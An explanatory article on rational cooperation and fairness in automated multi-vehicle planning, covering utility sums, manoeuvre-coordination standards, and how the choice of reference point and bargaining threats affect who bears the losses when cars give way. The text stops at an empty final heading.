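# Rational cooperation and fairness in multi-vehicle planning

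## Joint planning and the utility of a trajectory

Multi-vehicle planning is the problem of choosing movements for several vehicles that need the same piece of road at about the same time. In a motorway merge, a standard example, one car is nearing the end of the slip road while another is slightly behind it on the main lane, with the right of way. If the main-lane car holds its speed, the merging car has to stop, wait for a gap and pull away from standstill. If the main-lane car brakes slightly, the merging car can move in ahead of it and neither has to stop. Together the two cars save time and energy, but the main-lane car loses a little of both and gets nothing in return. Some researchers still count this as cooperation, which they call rational cooperation, because the combined result is better than it would have been without the help. Whether it is sensible to build this into cars depends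 first on what the planner adds up.

### Scoring a trajectory

Each vehicle, together with its driver or planning software, is an agent that chooses its own trajectory. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024), from the European telecommunications standards body, defines a trajectory as a planned path between two waypoints that also includes dynamic information such as heading, time and speed. Timing is critical in the merge because the main-lane car helps without leaving its lane. A joint plan is a set of trajectories, one for each vehicle involved, for the vehicles to drive together.

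A typical automated planner generates many candidate trajectories, throws out those that would hit something or that the car cannot physically drive, and gives each of the rest a score. In its simplest form the score for vehicle *i* is a weighted sum:

$$U_i = -(w_T T_i + w_E E_i + w_C C_i + w_S S_i)$$

Here T is the time the vehicle loses, E the energy it spends, C the discomfort of its passengers (hard braking, mostly) and S the risk it runs, for instance by leaving a very short gap. The weights w set how many seconds are worth a given amount of fuel or of comfort. Real planners differ in the terms they include, and many square some of them so that one hard brake counts for more than several soft ones. The result U is the utility of the trajectory for that vehicle. Cost is the same number with the sign reversed, so a planner that minimises cost and a planner that maximises utility do the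 same thing. Total utility is the plain sum over all the vehicles involved:

$$U = U_1 + U_2 + \dots + U_n$$

Some planners multiply the other vehicles' utility by a weight of its own, the cooperation factor λ, before adding it.

In an invented example of the merge, both cars weigh 1,500 kg, traffic is moving at 100 km/h and the merging car is doing 80 km/h. Each second lost counts as one point, as does every 100 kilojoules needed to get back up to 100 km/h. The example ignores comfort, risk and air drag.

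| | Main-lane car holds 100 km/h | Main-lane car slows to 90 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Main-lane car | 0 | −2.1 (1 s, 110 kJ) |
| Merging car | −19.8 (14 s, 580 kJ) | −3.1 (1 s, 210 kJ) |
| Total utility | −19.8 | −5.2 |

The merging car gains 16.7 points, the main-lane car loses 2.1, and the total rises by 14.6. The gain is much larger than the loss mainly because kinetic energy grows with the square of speed, so accelerating from standstill to 100 km/h takes more than five times the energy of accelerating from 90 back to 100.

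However, the sum covers only "the vehicles involved", so it depends on which vehicles someone decides to include. If the main-lane car has a queue close behind it, the followers have to slow as well. With seven followers each losing the same 2.1 points, the eight cars on the main lane lose 16.8 points between them, which cancels the gain. A planner that counted only the first two cars would still calculate a large improvement. Adding the points also assumes that a point means the same in both cars, which is easy to arrange on paper but has proved hard between two manufacturers.

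### Predicting the others, or planning for all of them

A planner can treat the other vehicles as moving obstacles. It predicts where they will go and then picks the best trajectory for its own vehicle around those predictions. In the merge, the merging car's planner predicts that the main-lane car will continue at 100 km/h, finds no gap, and stops the car. The main-lane car's planner predicts the stop and does not slow down. Both predictions are correct, but the planners miss the better joint plan because neither searches for one.

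A second drawback of prediction is that a vehicle's sensors cannot observe another vehicle's chosen route, its physical capabilities or how its occupants like to drive. ETSI points out that road users compensate by driving more slowly and waiting for larger gaps, which makes traffic as a whole less efficient. So even a vehicle that plans only for its own benefit stands to gain from knowing other vehicles' plans.

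The alternative is to search over joint plans, scoring whole combinations of trajectories by total utility. This finds the slight braking in the merge at once, but the search grows quickly. With ten candidate trajectories per vehicle, two cars give 100 combinations, four give 10,000 and six give a million. *Cooperatively Interacting Vehicles* (Stiller, Althoff and colleagues, 2024), which collects the results of a German research programme, describes ways to deal with this growth. One is to rank the vehicles by priority and let them plan accordingly, which reduces the complexity of the joint problem. Vehicles low in the order may get only what the others have left, and the programme's researchers studied several methods for changing the order over time.

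Another approach in the same volume treats the encounter as a Stackelberg game, a model from economics in which one player moves first and takes the other's reaction into account. A merging car that plans this way may start to edge across because it predicts that the main-lane car will brake. The planner can predict the other vehicle's reaction without giving any weight to that vehicle's utility, so planning this way isn't necessarily cooperative. For rational cooperation, joint planning must include the other vehicle's gains and losses in the total utility.

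Computing a joint plan does not give a car control over other cars. A merging car's planner can calculate that the main-lane car should slow to 90 km/h, but it can only control the merging car. It has to request the slowdown, signal for it, or rely on the other car to slow down unprompted.

### With radio messages and without them

Without radio, vehicles have to communicate through their movement. A main-lane car can slow down and open a gap to show a merging car that it may enter, as human drivers have always done. In the volume edited by Stiller and colleagues, a chapter by Trommler and others on automated cars and cyclists calls this implicit communication, as opposed to explicit signals such as lights. The chapter cites several studies in which vehicles and pedestrians in low-speed areas relied on implicit cues more often than on explicit ones. It also cites a reanalysis of everyday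 cycling data in which whoever reached the contested space first often took it, by speeding up or steering around. The frequencies found in places like car parks may not carry over to motorways, but implicit cues are surely ambiguous there too, because a car that brakes may be making room or braking for something else.

Vehicles that communicate by radio have to guess less about what the others will do. Maksimovski, Festag and Facchi (2021), in *A Survey on Decentralized Cooperative Maneuver Coordination for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, compared protocols that vehicles use to share their intentions and negotiate over them. The survey covers decentralized coordination, in which vehicles agree on a plan among themselves, rather than coordination by a central system that collects the information and sends out the plan.

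In the simplest protocol, every vehicle keeps broadcasting its planned trajectory. A vehicle that has to give way but would prefer a different trajectory broadcasts that one too. When a car wants to merge, for example, a main-lane car that is willing to help changes its own planned trajectory, and the merging car sees that the way is clear. The survey calls this implicit coordination because no car explicitly agrees to a request, even though the cars communicate by radio. A more formal protocol uses three messages. The merging car sends a request, the cars in its way reply with promises that contain alternative trajectories, and the merging car assembles a collision-free plan and confirms it. If a message is lost before the confirmation, no car changes course. If the confirmation reaches only one of two helpers, that car makes room unnecessarily, but this isn't dangerous. Another protocol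 reserves a stretch of road for a period of time instead of exchanging trajectories.

The protocol closest to the arithmetic above, from Llatser and others in 2019, assigns a cost to each trajectory. In the survey's example, vehicle A wants to change lanes. Its current plan has a cost of 0.7, which indicates that it needs help, and vehicle B's has a cost of −0.2, which indicates that it is willing to help. B offers two alternative trajectories for itself, with costs of 0.3 and 0.5, and A replies with two trajectories it would like to drive, with costs of −1.0 and −0.8. B then picks the combination with the lowest total cost. Any of the combinations lowers the total from 0.5 to −0.3 or less. A's cost falls by at least 1.5, while the cost to B, which makes the choice, rises by at least 0.5.

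ETSI builds on the same idea but leaves more room to refuse. Traffic law comes first. Where two planned trajectories conflict, the vehicle without the right of way has to adapt, and the vehicle with it may adapt if it finds the change acceptable. A vehicle that receives a request checks whether the requested trajectory collides with its own plan and, if so, looks for an alternative that would make room. It agrees only if the cost of that alternative is low enough. This differs from choosing the lowest total cost, because the vehicle judges the cost to itself, and a very large benefit to the other vehicle does not by itself oblige it to agree. The other vehicle's need can still count, however. In ETSI's example of a closed lane, a car about to run out of road is given a gap because a refusal would have such a high cost for it, while another car that also wants to change lanes is refused.

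To let vehicles compare these costs, ETSI puts them on a scale from −1 to +1. The value −1 represents the trajectory a vehicle would drive if every other equipped vehicle fully accommodated it, and +1 represents the greatest effort it would make for another vehicle. One suggested way to set the upper limit is to add a constant to the cost of the current trajectory. There is no standard formula, and ETSI acknowledges that two manufacturers will arrive at different values for the same trajectory.

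The difference can be large. Suppose two cars have identical internal costs: 10 for the ideal trajectory, 14 for the current one and 15 for making room. One maker sets the limit of effort at 20 and the other at 16. On a linear scale, the first car reports making room as 0 and the second as 0.67. The car with the lower limit appears to make the greater sacrifice, so a planner that adds up the reported numbers will tend to choose the other car to make room. ETSI says only that the values help to find a trend, and they seem unlikely to support more than that.

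### Standards, trials and cars on the road

The standards distinguish four levels of cooperation. Vehicles can share their status (position, speed), share their intent, seek agreement on a manoeuvre, or follow instructions from an authority such as the police. Negotiating a merge belongs to the third level, where most work is still theoretical or limited to test tracks.

In the United States, SAE's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023) is the first edition of a standard for coordinating maneuvers, with protocols between vehicles and a set of messages. In Europe, the ETSI document of April 2024 is a non-binding study that prepares a standard. *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (Leiva Ricart and Domingo Mateu, January 2026) describes the specification meant to follow that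 study, ETSI TS 103 561, as still "ongoing".

Their own trial closely resembles the merge described at the start. A prototype that drives itself on motorways, with a human ready to take over, received a message from a neighbouring car that was trying to cut in. The prototype slowed down to open a gap, and the two cars exchanged further messages to settle timing and trajectories. The negotiation worked in real time on a proving ground, where both cars had the necessary equipment. *Real-world implementation of maneuver coordination service for unsignalized intersections* (2025), from the Polytechnic University of Catalonia, applied the messages to junctions without traffic lights, using a priority system that also includes pedestrians and other vulnerable road users.

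Research on these ideas is not very new, but deployment lags behind it. The *White Paper Connected and Cooperative Automated Driving (CCAD)* (2023), from the CAR 2 CAR Communication Consortium, an association of vehicle makers and suppliers, lists eleven projects on cooperative automated driving, several of them on merging. The consortium's *Looking proudly back at 2025 and enthusiastically forward to 2026* highlights warnings about wrong-way and unresponsive drivers, support for bicycles, and a demonstration of priority for public transport, but not manoeuvre negotiation. Deployment has gone further in one respect off public roads. 5GAA (2025), an association of car and telecoms companies, reports that some carmakers have begun to use automated vehicle marshalling, in which an outside system guides driverless cars, at their production sites. However, one operator runs the whole site, so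 the cars do not need to negotiate with each other.

There is no clear public evidence that any driverless taxi service negotiates manoeuvres with other vehicles by radio, and no plain denial either. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a predict-then-plan design, in which the system predicts what other road users will do, generates trajectories for its own car and passes them through a separate safety check. However, a company blog post may not mention everything on board. An older Waymo page on cybersecurity, from about 2019, said that the computer that determines the car's movements was designed to be protected from its wireless connections. Such a design would not rule out negotiation, but it would make it harder to accept a request from an unknown car.

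Driverless cars from different companies now get in each other's way. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) relays a passenger's account of a Waymo that turned into the wrong lane and stopped nose to nose with a Tesla Cybercab, while a second Waymo waited right behind the Cybercab. Whether the cars could exchange messages is unknown. For the Cybercab to back out, the second Waymo would have had to reverse first, putting itself at some disadvantage even though it had not caused the blockage.

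## Rational cooperation as a gain in total utility

The definition goes back to two engineers at Volkswagen. Düring and Pascheka (2014), in *Cooperative decentralized decision making for conflict resolution among autonomous agents*, proposed to settle by arithmetic whether a behaviour is cooperative: compute the total utility and compare it with a reference utility. In symbols, a joint plan counts as cooperative if

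$$\sum_i U_i(\text{plan}) > \sum_i U_i(\text{reference})$$

This condition compares only total utilities, so a plan can meet it even if one of the vehicles does worse than before. In *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Continuous Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Kurzer, Engelhorn and Zöllner (2018) wrote that cooperation "does not need to be beneficial for each agent" as long as the combined utility increases relative to a reference point. They called this "rational cooperation".

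Robotics researchers had already used total utility in much the same way. *Structuring Cooperative Behavior Planning Implementations for Automated Driving* (Ulbrich, Grossjohann and colleagues, 2015) quotes an older definition by Cao and others, under which a group of robots cooperates if some underlying mechanism raises the total utility of the system. It also quotes Norman's much narrower definition, which requires agents to act together "for a common purpose and for common benefit". A car that makes room to its own disadvantage can cooperate in Cao's sense but hardly in Norman's, because the benefit isn't common.

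### Three plans for one merge

Suppose a main-lane car and a merging car reach the end of a slip road at the same moment. Without coordination both hesitate, and both lose time. Take that outcome as the reference point and count each car's gain from it in seconds, with invented numbers:

| | Main-lane car | Merging car | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference: both hesitate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Plan A: main-lane car brakes, merging car goes first | −1 | +11 | +10 |
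| Plan B: main-lane car changes lane | +2 | +6 | +8 |
| Plan C: main-lane car speeds up, merging car slots in behind | +3 | +3 | +6 |

All of these plans beat the reference, so the definition permits any of them. Düring and Pascheka's algorithm searches for the combination of manoeuvres with the highest total utility, which in this example is plan A. Maximising the total therefore leaves the main-lane car a second worse off than it would have been without coordination, although plans B and C would both have left it better off.

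*Decentralized Planning of Macro-Actions for Cooperative Automated Vehicles* (Zhou, 2018), a master's thesis that Kurzer co-advised, presents the 2014 definition as a diagram. Each axis shows one vehicle's utility, and a line with a slope of −1 runs through the reference point. Every plan above the line is cooperative. The slope means that a second lost by one car cancels a second gained by the other. Zhou divides the cooperative plans into altruistic, rational and egoistic ones, depending on who gains and who loses. If a vehicle's plan is altruistic when it loses and egoistic when the other vehicle loses, "rational" must mean that both gain.

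The term "rational cooperation" is ambiguous in Kurzer, Engelhorn and Zöllner, who put it in brackets straight after the words about benefiting each agent. It may name their whole idea, that a rise in total utility is enough. But if they had the labels in Zhou's diagram in mind, it names only the case in which each agent benefits, and their sentence means that cooperation need not be rational in this sense. The second reading is at least as plausible as the first. The test for cooperation is a rise in total utility on either reading. The broad sense is the useful one for asking who bears the losses, and "mutual gain" is a clearer name for the narrow one.

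### Yielding by accident, by law or under pressure

Besides the inequality, the 2014 definition, as Ulbrich and colleagues quote it, makes cooperation an attribute of a behaviour, not of an agent, and relative to another agent and a particular total utility function. The situation must also be "coupled", and the agent must raise the total "knowingly and willingly". *Rating Cooperative Driving* (Burger, Orzechowski and colleagues, 2017) reports this last condition too, under which an agent does not cooperate if its behaviour is unintentional or if legislation or physical law leaves it no choice.

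A main-lane driver might let the car slow down while reaching for sunglasses. If the merging car takes the gap that opens, the result is exactly plan A, and the total rises by ten seconds. The driver did not cooperate, because they never noticed the merging car, though an observer would probably think they had.

Another driver waits at a narrow stretch of road because a sign gives priority to oncoming traffic. The driver knows that the oncoming car benefits, but this isn't cooperation if the driver would have gone ahead without the sign. Calculating the gain in total utility gives the same answer if law-abiding driving is the reference point, because the reference already includes the wait and the gain is zero. The case is less clear if the driver would have waited anyway. The law then required the wait but did not cause it, and the wording that Ulbrich and Burger quote does not settle whether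 such a wait is cooperation.

Burger and colleagues translate "knowingly and willingly" into terms that apply to software. A vehicle cooperates in its manoeuvres if it includes the other agents' utility in its planning in order to raise total utility above what it would be if the vehicle optimised only for itself. One could test this by removing the other vehicle's utility from the calculation and seeing whether the trajectory changes. A car that leaves long gaps because its passengers like them would drive the same way, so it isn't cooperating, even if merging cars use the gaps.

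In their own example, a car travelling at 130 km/h on a motorway approaches another that is joining at 70 km/h. The faster car moves to the empty left lane, expecting this to help the other car more than it disadvantages itself. That expectation could be wrong, for instance if the car overlooked an even faster one that now has to brake hard. The 2014 wording requires an actual increase in total utility, so a well-meant manoeuvre that fails to produce one would not qualify.

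Taken literally, the conditions also cover a case that few people would call cooperation. Suppose a merging driver pushes in, knowing that the main-lane car will have to brake. The outcome is again −1 and +11, so the merging driver has knowingly and willingly raised the total by ten seconds. Under the conditions, the merging driver therefore cooperated, but the main-lane driver, who braked only to avoid a crash, did not. In Zhou's scheme, this would be egoistic cooperation.

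Planners can discourage such behaviour through the cost function. In *Towards Cooperative Motion Planning for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, Naumann and Stiller (2017) add up the costs of all vehicles but give extra weight to the discomfort of a vehicle with the right of way, so ignoring its priority adds more to the total. In their simulated T-junction, the best solution then left that vehicle undisturbed. However, a sum of costs doesn't show whether a vehicle yields willingly or is forced to. The extra weight applies even when the main-lane driver would be glad to brake, which makes plan A look worse than it is.

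### Altruism, Pareto improvements and compensation

In *The Need for Cooperative Automated Driving*, Mertens, Knies and colleagues (2020) sort interactions by how they affect each side's costs. They distinguish four motives and count an action as cooperative if it lowers the costs of others or of everyone involved. They do not require the total cost to fall.

| Motive | Own costs | Others' costs | Cooperative for Mertens and colleagues? | Total utility |
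|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutualism | fall | fall | yes | rises |
| Altruism | rise | fall | yes | rises if the others gain more than the agent loses |
| Selfishness | fall | rise | no | rises if the agent gains more than the others lose |
| Spite | rise | rise | no | falls |

The two approaches agree about mutualism and spite but disagree about a driver who gives up five seconds to save somebody else two. Mertens and colleagues count this as cooperative because it is altruistic, although it lowers total utility. The approaches can also disagree about a selfish act whose benefits exceed the harm. In Plan A, the main-lane car acts altruistically and the merging car acts selfishly, and Mertens and colleagues accept that altruism needs a selfish counterpart. *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021) also calls automated cars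 "altruistic" when they compromise on their own utility to open a gap for a merging vehicle. The same manoeuvre can therefore be called rational cooperation in one paper and altruism in another.

Economists would first ask whether a plan is a Pareto improvement, meaning that nobody loses and at least one party gains. Plans B and C are Pareto improvements on the reference, and plan A is not. *Negotiating Socially Optimal Allocations of Resources* (2011), which deals with agents that trade resources, calls such deals "cooperatively rational". Despite the similar name, this requirement is stricter than "rational cooperation", because every such deal raises total welfare but many changes that raise total welfare leave someone worse off.

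Plan A is nevertheless Pareto-optimal, because neither B nor C makes one car better off without making the other worse off. Any plan with the highest total is Pareto-optimal, since a change that helped one vehicle and hurt none would raise the total. A manufacturer could therefore truthfully advertise its planner as Pareto-optimal even if every plan it chose meant a loss for the customer.

The total-utility test most closely resembles the Kaldor–Hicks test in economics, which Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. A change passes if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they actually pay. The two tests can give different results here because drivers cannot transfer time to each other, so the compensation has to be something like money. Plan A saves the merging driver eleven seconds and delays the main-lane driver by one. Suppose the main-lane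 driver is late for a flight and would pay 20 cents to save a second, while the merging driver is in no hurry and would pay 1 cent. The merging driver's gain is then worth 11 cents, which is less than the main-lane driver's loss of 20, so Plan A fails the Kaldor–Hicks test even though it reduces total time. A well-known drawback of using money is that people with more of it can offer more for the same second.

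In the 1980s, the AI researchers Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth studied cooperation without assuming that agents wish each other well. In their work on deals among rational agents, each agent has its own goals and agrees to a deal only if the deal serves them. In the merge, this condition is individual rationality, which requires that neither car end up worse off than at the reference point. It rules out plan A, and B has the highest total of the remaining plans. Protecting the main-lane car from any loss therefore lowers the total by two seconds.

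*Coalitional Control for Self-Organizing Agents* (2021) shows how the total and individual conditions are related. Two groups of agents can benefit from merging only if their joint cost is lower than the sum of their separate costs. They actually merge if, in addition, neither group's share of the joint cost exceeds its separate cost. A better total is necessary for agreement, but it is sufficient only if the agents can transfer value between them. Such a transfer makes plan A acceptable again. If the merging driver gives the main-lane driver something worth four seconds, the gains become +3 and +7, and both prefer this to plan B. Any transfer worth more than three and less than five seconds has the same effect.

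### Whose rationality?

In game theory, "rational" usually describes someone who does what is best for themselves, given what the others do. A main-lane driver who agrees to plan A without a payment acts against their own interest. Their choice is rational only if the two cars are treated as a single decision-maker that aims to save as much total time as possible, regardless of which car saves it.

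Raub, Buskens and Corten (2014) describe a tension between individual and collective rationality in dilemma games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Players who each choose rationally reach an outcome that is worse for all of them than some alternative, and cooperation means a Pareto improvement on that outcome. A one-off choice between plan A and the reference is not a dilemma of this type, because the main-lane driver saves a second by refusing plan A and so would not be better off under it.

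With many cars, the situation becomes more like a dilemma. Mertens and colleagues describe heavy trucks on a slip road, where every driver on the main lane would rather the next one slowed down. If nobody does, the first truck has to stop at the end of the slip road, and other vehicles, including fast cars, get stuck behind it. Letting the truck in also requires a greater sacrifice with every refusal, since it now has to pull away from standstill. A driver who refuses today may be stuck behind such a truck tomorrow, and could reasonably prefer a rule that everybody makes room.

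The theory of team reasoning offers another way to make sense of plan A. *Choosing to Cooperate* (2020) describes this theory, which Michael Bacharach developed to explain why people cooperate in experiments more than standard game theory predicts. In it, people choose as members of a team instead of trying to maximise their own utility. A driver who asks "what should the two of us do?" and cares about their total utility will choose plan A without making a mistake. However, strangers on a motorway may not think of each other as a team.

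*Implicit Cooperative Decision-Making for Automated Vehicles* (Kurzer, 2023) later used "rational" in its individual sense, requiring humans and automated vehicles to select the actions that maximise their return. The two senses are compatible for software because the programmer decides what the return contains, although nobody can adjust a human driver's preferences in this way. In Kurzer's planner, if a main-lane car's cooperation factor gives full weight to the merging car's reward, the main-lane car maximises its own return by choosing plan A, and is rational in both senses.

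### Why accept a loss?

One could argue that cars should choose plan A because everybody does better in the long run if all cars maximise total utility. The argument assumes that small losses allow large gains, and that drivers sometimes give way and sometimes benefit, so the losses and gains even out. It also assumes that the utilities of different vehicles are comparable, so a planner can tell when a gain is larger than a loss.

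The definition does not guarantee that losses are small. A plan that delays one car by 60 seconds and saves another 61 meets it just as well as plan A does. To keep losses small, a planner needs a separate limit on what it may demand of one vehicle. Burger and colleagues suggest such a limit when they say that cooperative planning should secure each agent's interests at least to a minimum extent, but they don't say what that minimum is.

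Whether a loss is small also depends on the cost function. Düring and Pascheka simulated motorway scenarios with two automated vehicles and used mean-square acceleration as each vehicle's cost. This measure penalises hard braking heavily, but it assigns no loss to a car that follows a slow truck at constant speed, however late the car arrives.

Comparing utilities takes strong assumptions. According to Zhou, the 2014 algorithm assumes that every agent's utility can be estimated perfectly and that the utilities are "perfect substitutes". *Decentralized Cooperative Planning for Automated Vehicles with Hierarchical Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Kurzer, Zhou and Zöllner, 2018) gives all vehicles identical reward functions. If all cars do the same calculation with the same numbers, they can arrive at the same plan without negotiating. But these assumptions ignore the difference between a driver who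 is late and one who isn't. If each second matters twice as much to the main-lane driver, plan A is worth 9 and plan B is worth 10, and a planner that treats the two drivers alike chooses plan A even though its aim is to maximize total utility.

Naumann and Stiller equate the ability to cooperate with the ability to estimate a solution's costs to others. Vehicles with radio could share their costs instead of estimating them, but Ulbrich and colleagues point out that an agent gains from reporting false costs. In the merge, the main-lane car could report a four-second loss under plan A instead of its actual one-second loss. The reported total for A would then drop to 7, the planner would switch to B, and the car would gain two seconds instead of losing one. Ulbrich and colleagues doubt that cooperation at this level can work without a mechanism, such as a system of trust, that penalises selfish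 misreporting.

The argument depends mainly on the premise that roles alternate, which makes a main-lane driver's loss somewhat like an insurance premium. Drivers must receive cooperation about as often as they give it, with similar amounts at stake. Naumann and Stiller cite a study of German traffic that found roughly one cooperative action per hour per road user. Someone who drives for an hour a day would then take part in a few hundred a year. That is enough for luck to average out, but lasting differences remain. A commuter who passes a busy slip road every morning will give way there far more often than one who joins from it. A heavy truck gains more than a car from not having to stop, so a planner that maximises total utility will tend to favour the truck whenever the two meet. Mertens and colleagues add the case of the free-rider, a car that often requests cooperation but never grants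 it. As long as most others cooperate, the free-rider achieves very low costs and hardly raises theirs.

If roles do not alternate, cooperating is no longer in the main-lane driver's own interest, and only the gain in total utility can justify that driver's loss. John Rawls objected that utilitarianism treats a group of separate people as if they were one person, and his objection applies here. Losing one second to save eleven is sensible when the same person does both, but in plan A somebody else saves the eleven seconds. A driver who is always in the main lane can fairly ask why that is a reason to brake.

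## The reference point from which gains are counted

Whether a driver loses by giving way depends on what would have happened otherwise. In *Bewertung kooperativer Verhaltensplanung für automatisierte Fahrzeuge auf Autobahnen*, a German doctoral thesis on cooperative planning for motorways, Knies (2022) points out that Düring and Pascheka never specify the behaviour on which their reference utility is based, and that the label a manoeuvre gets depends decisively on this behaviour.

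### One plan, three verdicts

Suppose that plan A, in which the main-lane car brakes and the merging car goes first, delays each car by one second compared with having the road to itself. The gains then depend on the delays the cars would have had without the plan:

| Without cooperation | Delays (main-lane, merging) | Gains under plan A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main-lane car keeps its speed, merging car has to wait | 0 s, 12 s | −1, +11 | +10 |
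| Both brake clumsily | 3 s, 2 s | +2, +1 | +3 |
| Each car has an empty road | 0 s, 0 s | −1, −1 | −2 |

The cars drive the same trajectories in every row. Yet the main-lane driver does the other a favour in the top row and profits in the middle one, while both cars seem to have harmed themselves in the bottom one. In Düring and Pascheka's diagram, as Knies reproduces it, the plan would count as altruistic-cooperative, rational-cooperative and irrational-uncooperative respectively. Knies takes "rational" to mean that both vehicles gain, which supports the narrower reading of that word. If the baseline is the empty road, nothing two cars did to accommodate each other would count as cooperation, because no car can do better than its own ideal.

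The choice of reference point does not affect a planner that only maximises total utility, because moving it changes every plan's total by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. A reference point is needed to judge whether a plan is cooperative, whether any vehicle ends up worse off, and how much compensation a vehicle that gains owes one that loses. It can also change which plan is chosen if the planner treats losses differently from gains.

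### What would have happened otherwise?

Burger and colleagues consider an on-ramp where a car at 130 km/h approaches one joining at 70 km/h. Their reference is whatever suits the faster car best within traffic law. That car stays in its lane at its desired speed, much as it would under adaptive cruise control and a lane-keeping assistant, and reacts to the other car only if the situation becomes critical. Compared with this reference, moving to the left lane is a small sacrifice for the faster car.

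This is a sensible baseline, but the faster car's best action depends on what it expects the slower one to do. If the slower car will wait, the faster one should carry on at 130. If the slower car will pull out at 70 regardless, moving left is the best way for the faster one to avoid braking hard, and the same lane change is then selfish rather than cooperative. Knies raises this problem for game-theoretic planners in general, because a game can have several solutions and it may not be clear which strategy to expect from the other player.

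Right-of-way rules often remove the ambiguity, so the outcome under those rules is an obvious candidate for the baseline. However, the rules give no car priority at a junction with a car waiting on every arm, a case Burger and colleagues mention. Naumann and Stiller simulated a narrow stretch of road where the law also gives neither car priority. Without a sign, their planner let the closer car through first because that gave the lowest total cost. A priority sign could overrule this solution, even though it was the most comfortable one for the two cars together. Letting the closer car go first is a concession only if a sign gives the other car priority.

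A third possibility is to count from the plan that a vehicle is already driving, which ETSI calls its "reference trajectory". This trajectory is always available to the car, but it keeps changing. Suppose a main-lane car accepts a request that delays it by half a second. Its slower trajectory then becomes the reference for the next request. After six such requests, the latest loss still counts as half a second, though the driver would surely count all three seconds lost since the first request.

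Mertens and Buchholz (2025), in *Generalized Coordination of Partially Cooperative Urban Traffic*, use the current plan to keep their planner from changing the crossing order too often. The planner runs on a roadside server and can temporarily override right of way at junctions, roundabouts and narrowings. It re-evaluates the crossing order five times a second and adds a one-second penalty for each pair of vehicles whose order differs from the previous plan, so a swap has to save at least a second. This keeps the plan stable but does not protect the vehicle that originally had priority, because once that vehicle has lost its place, the same penalty applies to giving it back.

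Mertens and Buchholz measure lost time relative to driving at the speed limit, while Knies measures it relative to driving at each driver's preferred speed. A driver who prefers to drive at 40 km/h where the limit is 50, and does so, loses no time by Knies's measure but loses 0.2 seconds per second of driving by Mertens and Buchholz's. Both measures use driving on an empty road as the reference point. They work well for ranking plans but can't be used to decide whether a plan is cooperative.

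In Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, the choice of baseline changes how the car drives. Their planner minimises

$$C = C_{\text{own}} + \lambda_c \max(0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{ref}})$$

where $C_H$ is the cost to a human driver nearby, $C_H^{\text{ref}}$ is what that driver's cost would have been at the baseline, and $\lambda_c$ is a weight. The car pays for making the human worse off than the baseline and gets no credit for making them better off. Sun and colleagues justify this with prospect theory, a psychological model in which people weigh losses more heavily than gains.

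The courtesy term, which measures harm to the human driver, was tested with three baselines: the automated car is absent, does everything it can to help the human, or carries on as before. In one simulated scene, a human driver wants to turn right while the automated car approaches from the left. If the automated car were absent or fully helpful, the human could turn at once. Making them wait therefore counts as harm, and the automated car slows down to let them in. If the automated car is instead assumed to carry on as before, the human would have had to wait anyway. Going first then does no additional harm, and braking would delay the automated car without lowering the courtesy term, so it goes first.

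In the lane-change and left-turn scenes, all three baselines gave the same result because the human would have kept their speed in each case. The baseline made a difference only where the human would otherwise have had to give way. These were simulations with a modelled driver who always responds optimally, but the reasoning does not depend on that. The absent-car baseline looks too generous once both cars use it, since each could claim compensation for the other's presence on the road.

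### Threats and entitlements

If gains are measured from what a car would otherwise do, the car can benefit by threatening to do something worse. Suppose the two cars in the merge can pay each other and agree to split the total gain equally. If the main-lane car would otherwise keep its speed, the total gain from plan A is 10 seconds. Each car should end up 5 seconds ahead, so the merging car pays the main-lane car the equivalent of 6 seconds.

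Now suppose the merging car announces that it will push in if there is no agreement. The main-lane car would have to brake hard, and the delays would be 5 seconds for the main-lane car and 2 for the merging car. Counted from there, plan A gains the cars 4 seconds and 1 second. An equal split gives each of them 2.5, so the main-lane car now has to pay 1.5. The merging car has turned a bill of 6 seconds into an income of 1.5, although both cars drive plan A exactly as before. The threat is believable, too, because the merging car would rather lose 2 seconds by pushing in than 12 by waiting. (In bargaining theory the baseline is called the disagreement point, and the same weakness appears there.)

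The main-lane car can also threaten to close the gap. If the merging car would then have to wait 20 seconds instead of 12, the total gain would rise to 18 and the payment to the main-lane car would rise from 6 to 10.

Burger and colleagues' baseline rules out pushing in, which violates the right of way. It also rules out closing the gap. That might be legal, but a car that optimises only its own utility has no reason to do it unless it expects a payment. So the baseline has to be what the car would do if no deal were possible.

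Besides reporting false costs, a car can inflate its losses through a higher desired speed, which the driver sets as with today's cruise control. By Knies's formula, a car stuck at 100 km/h for 20 seconds loses 4.6 seconds if its desired speed is 130 km/h, and 7.5 seconds if its desired speed is 160 km/h. But at the higher setting, the planner will also try to drive at 160 km/h whenever the road is clear.

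Right of way acts as an entitlement because it determines whose delay counts as a sacrifice. Suppose the law instead required main-lane cars to make room. Plan A would then be the legal outcome, and the gains from it would be 0 and 0. The main-lane driver would lose the same second as before, but it would no longer be a favour, so the driver could ask for nothing in return. If the driver refused to brake, the gains would be +1 for that driver and −11 for the other, and the refusal would look like an offence rather than a decision not to help. The rule determines who has to ask and, if there are payments, who has to pay, but it doesn't change the total delay of each plan.

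How much protection the entitlement gives depends on the planner. In the negotiated form of cooperation that Burger and colleagues describe, a vehicle with right of way can weight its own utility so heavily that no alternative is good enough. In their example, a car is stuck behind a truck at 60 km/h on a country road. If the road is wide enough, the vehicles could agree to shift sideways and create a temporary third lane for overtaking, but a vehicle with right of way could block this. At their highest level of cooperation, all utilities count equally and no vehicle decides for itself. They argue that such a group would not need traffic rules. The main-lane driver would also have no special claim to the main lane.

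### Is a second worth the same to everyone?

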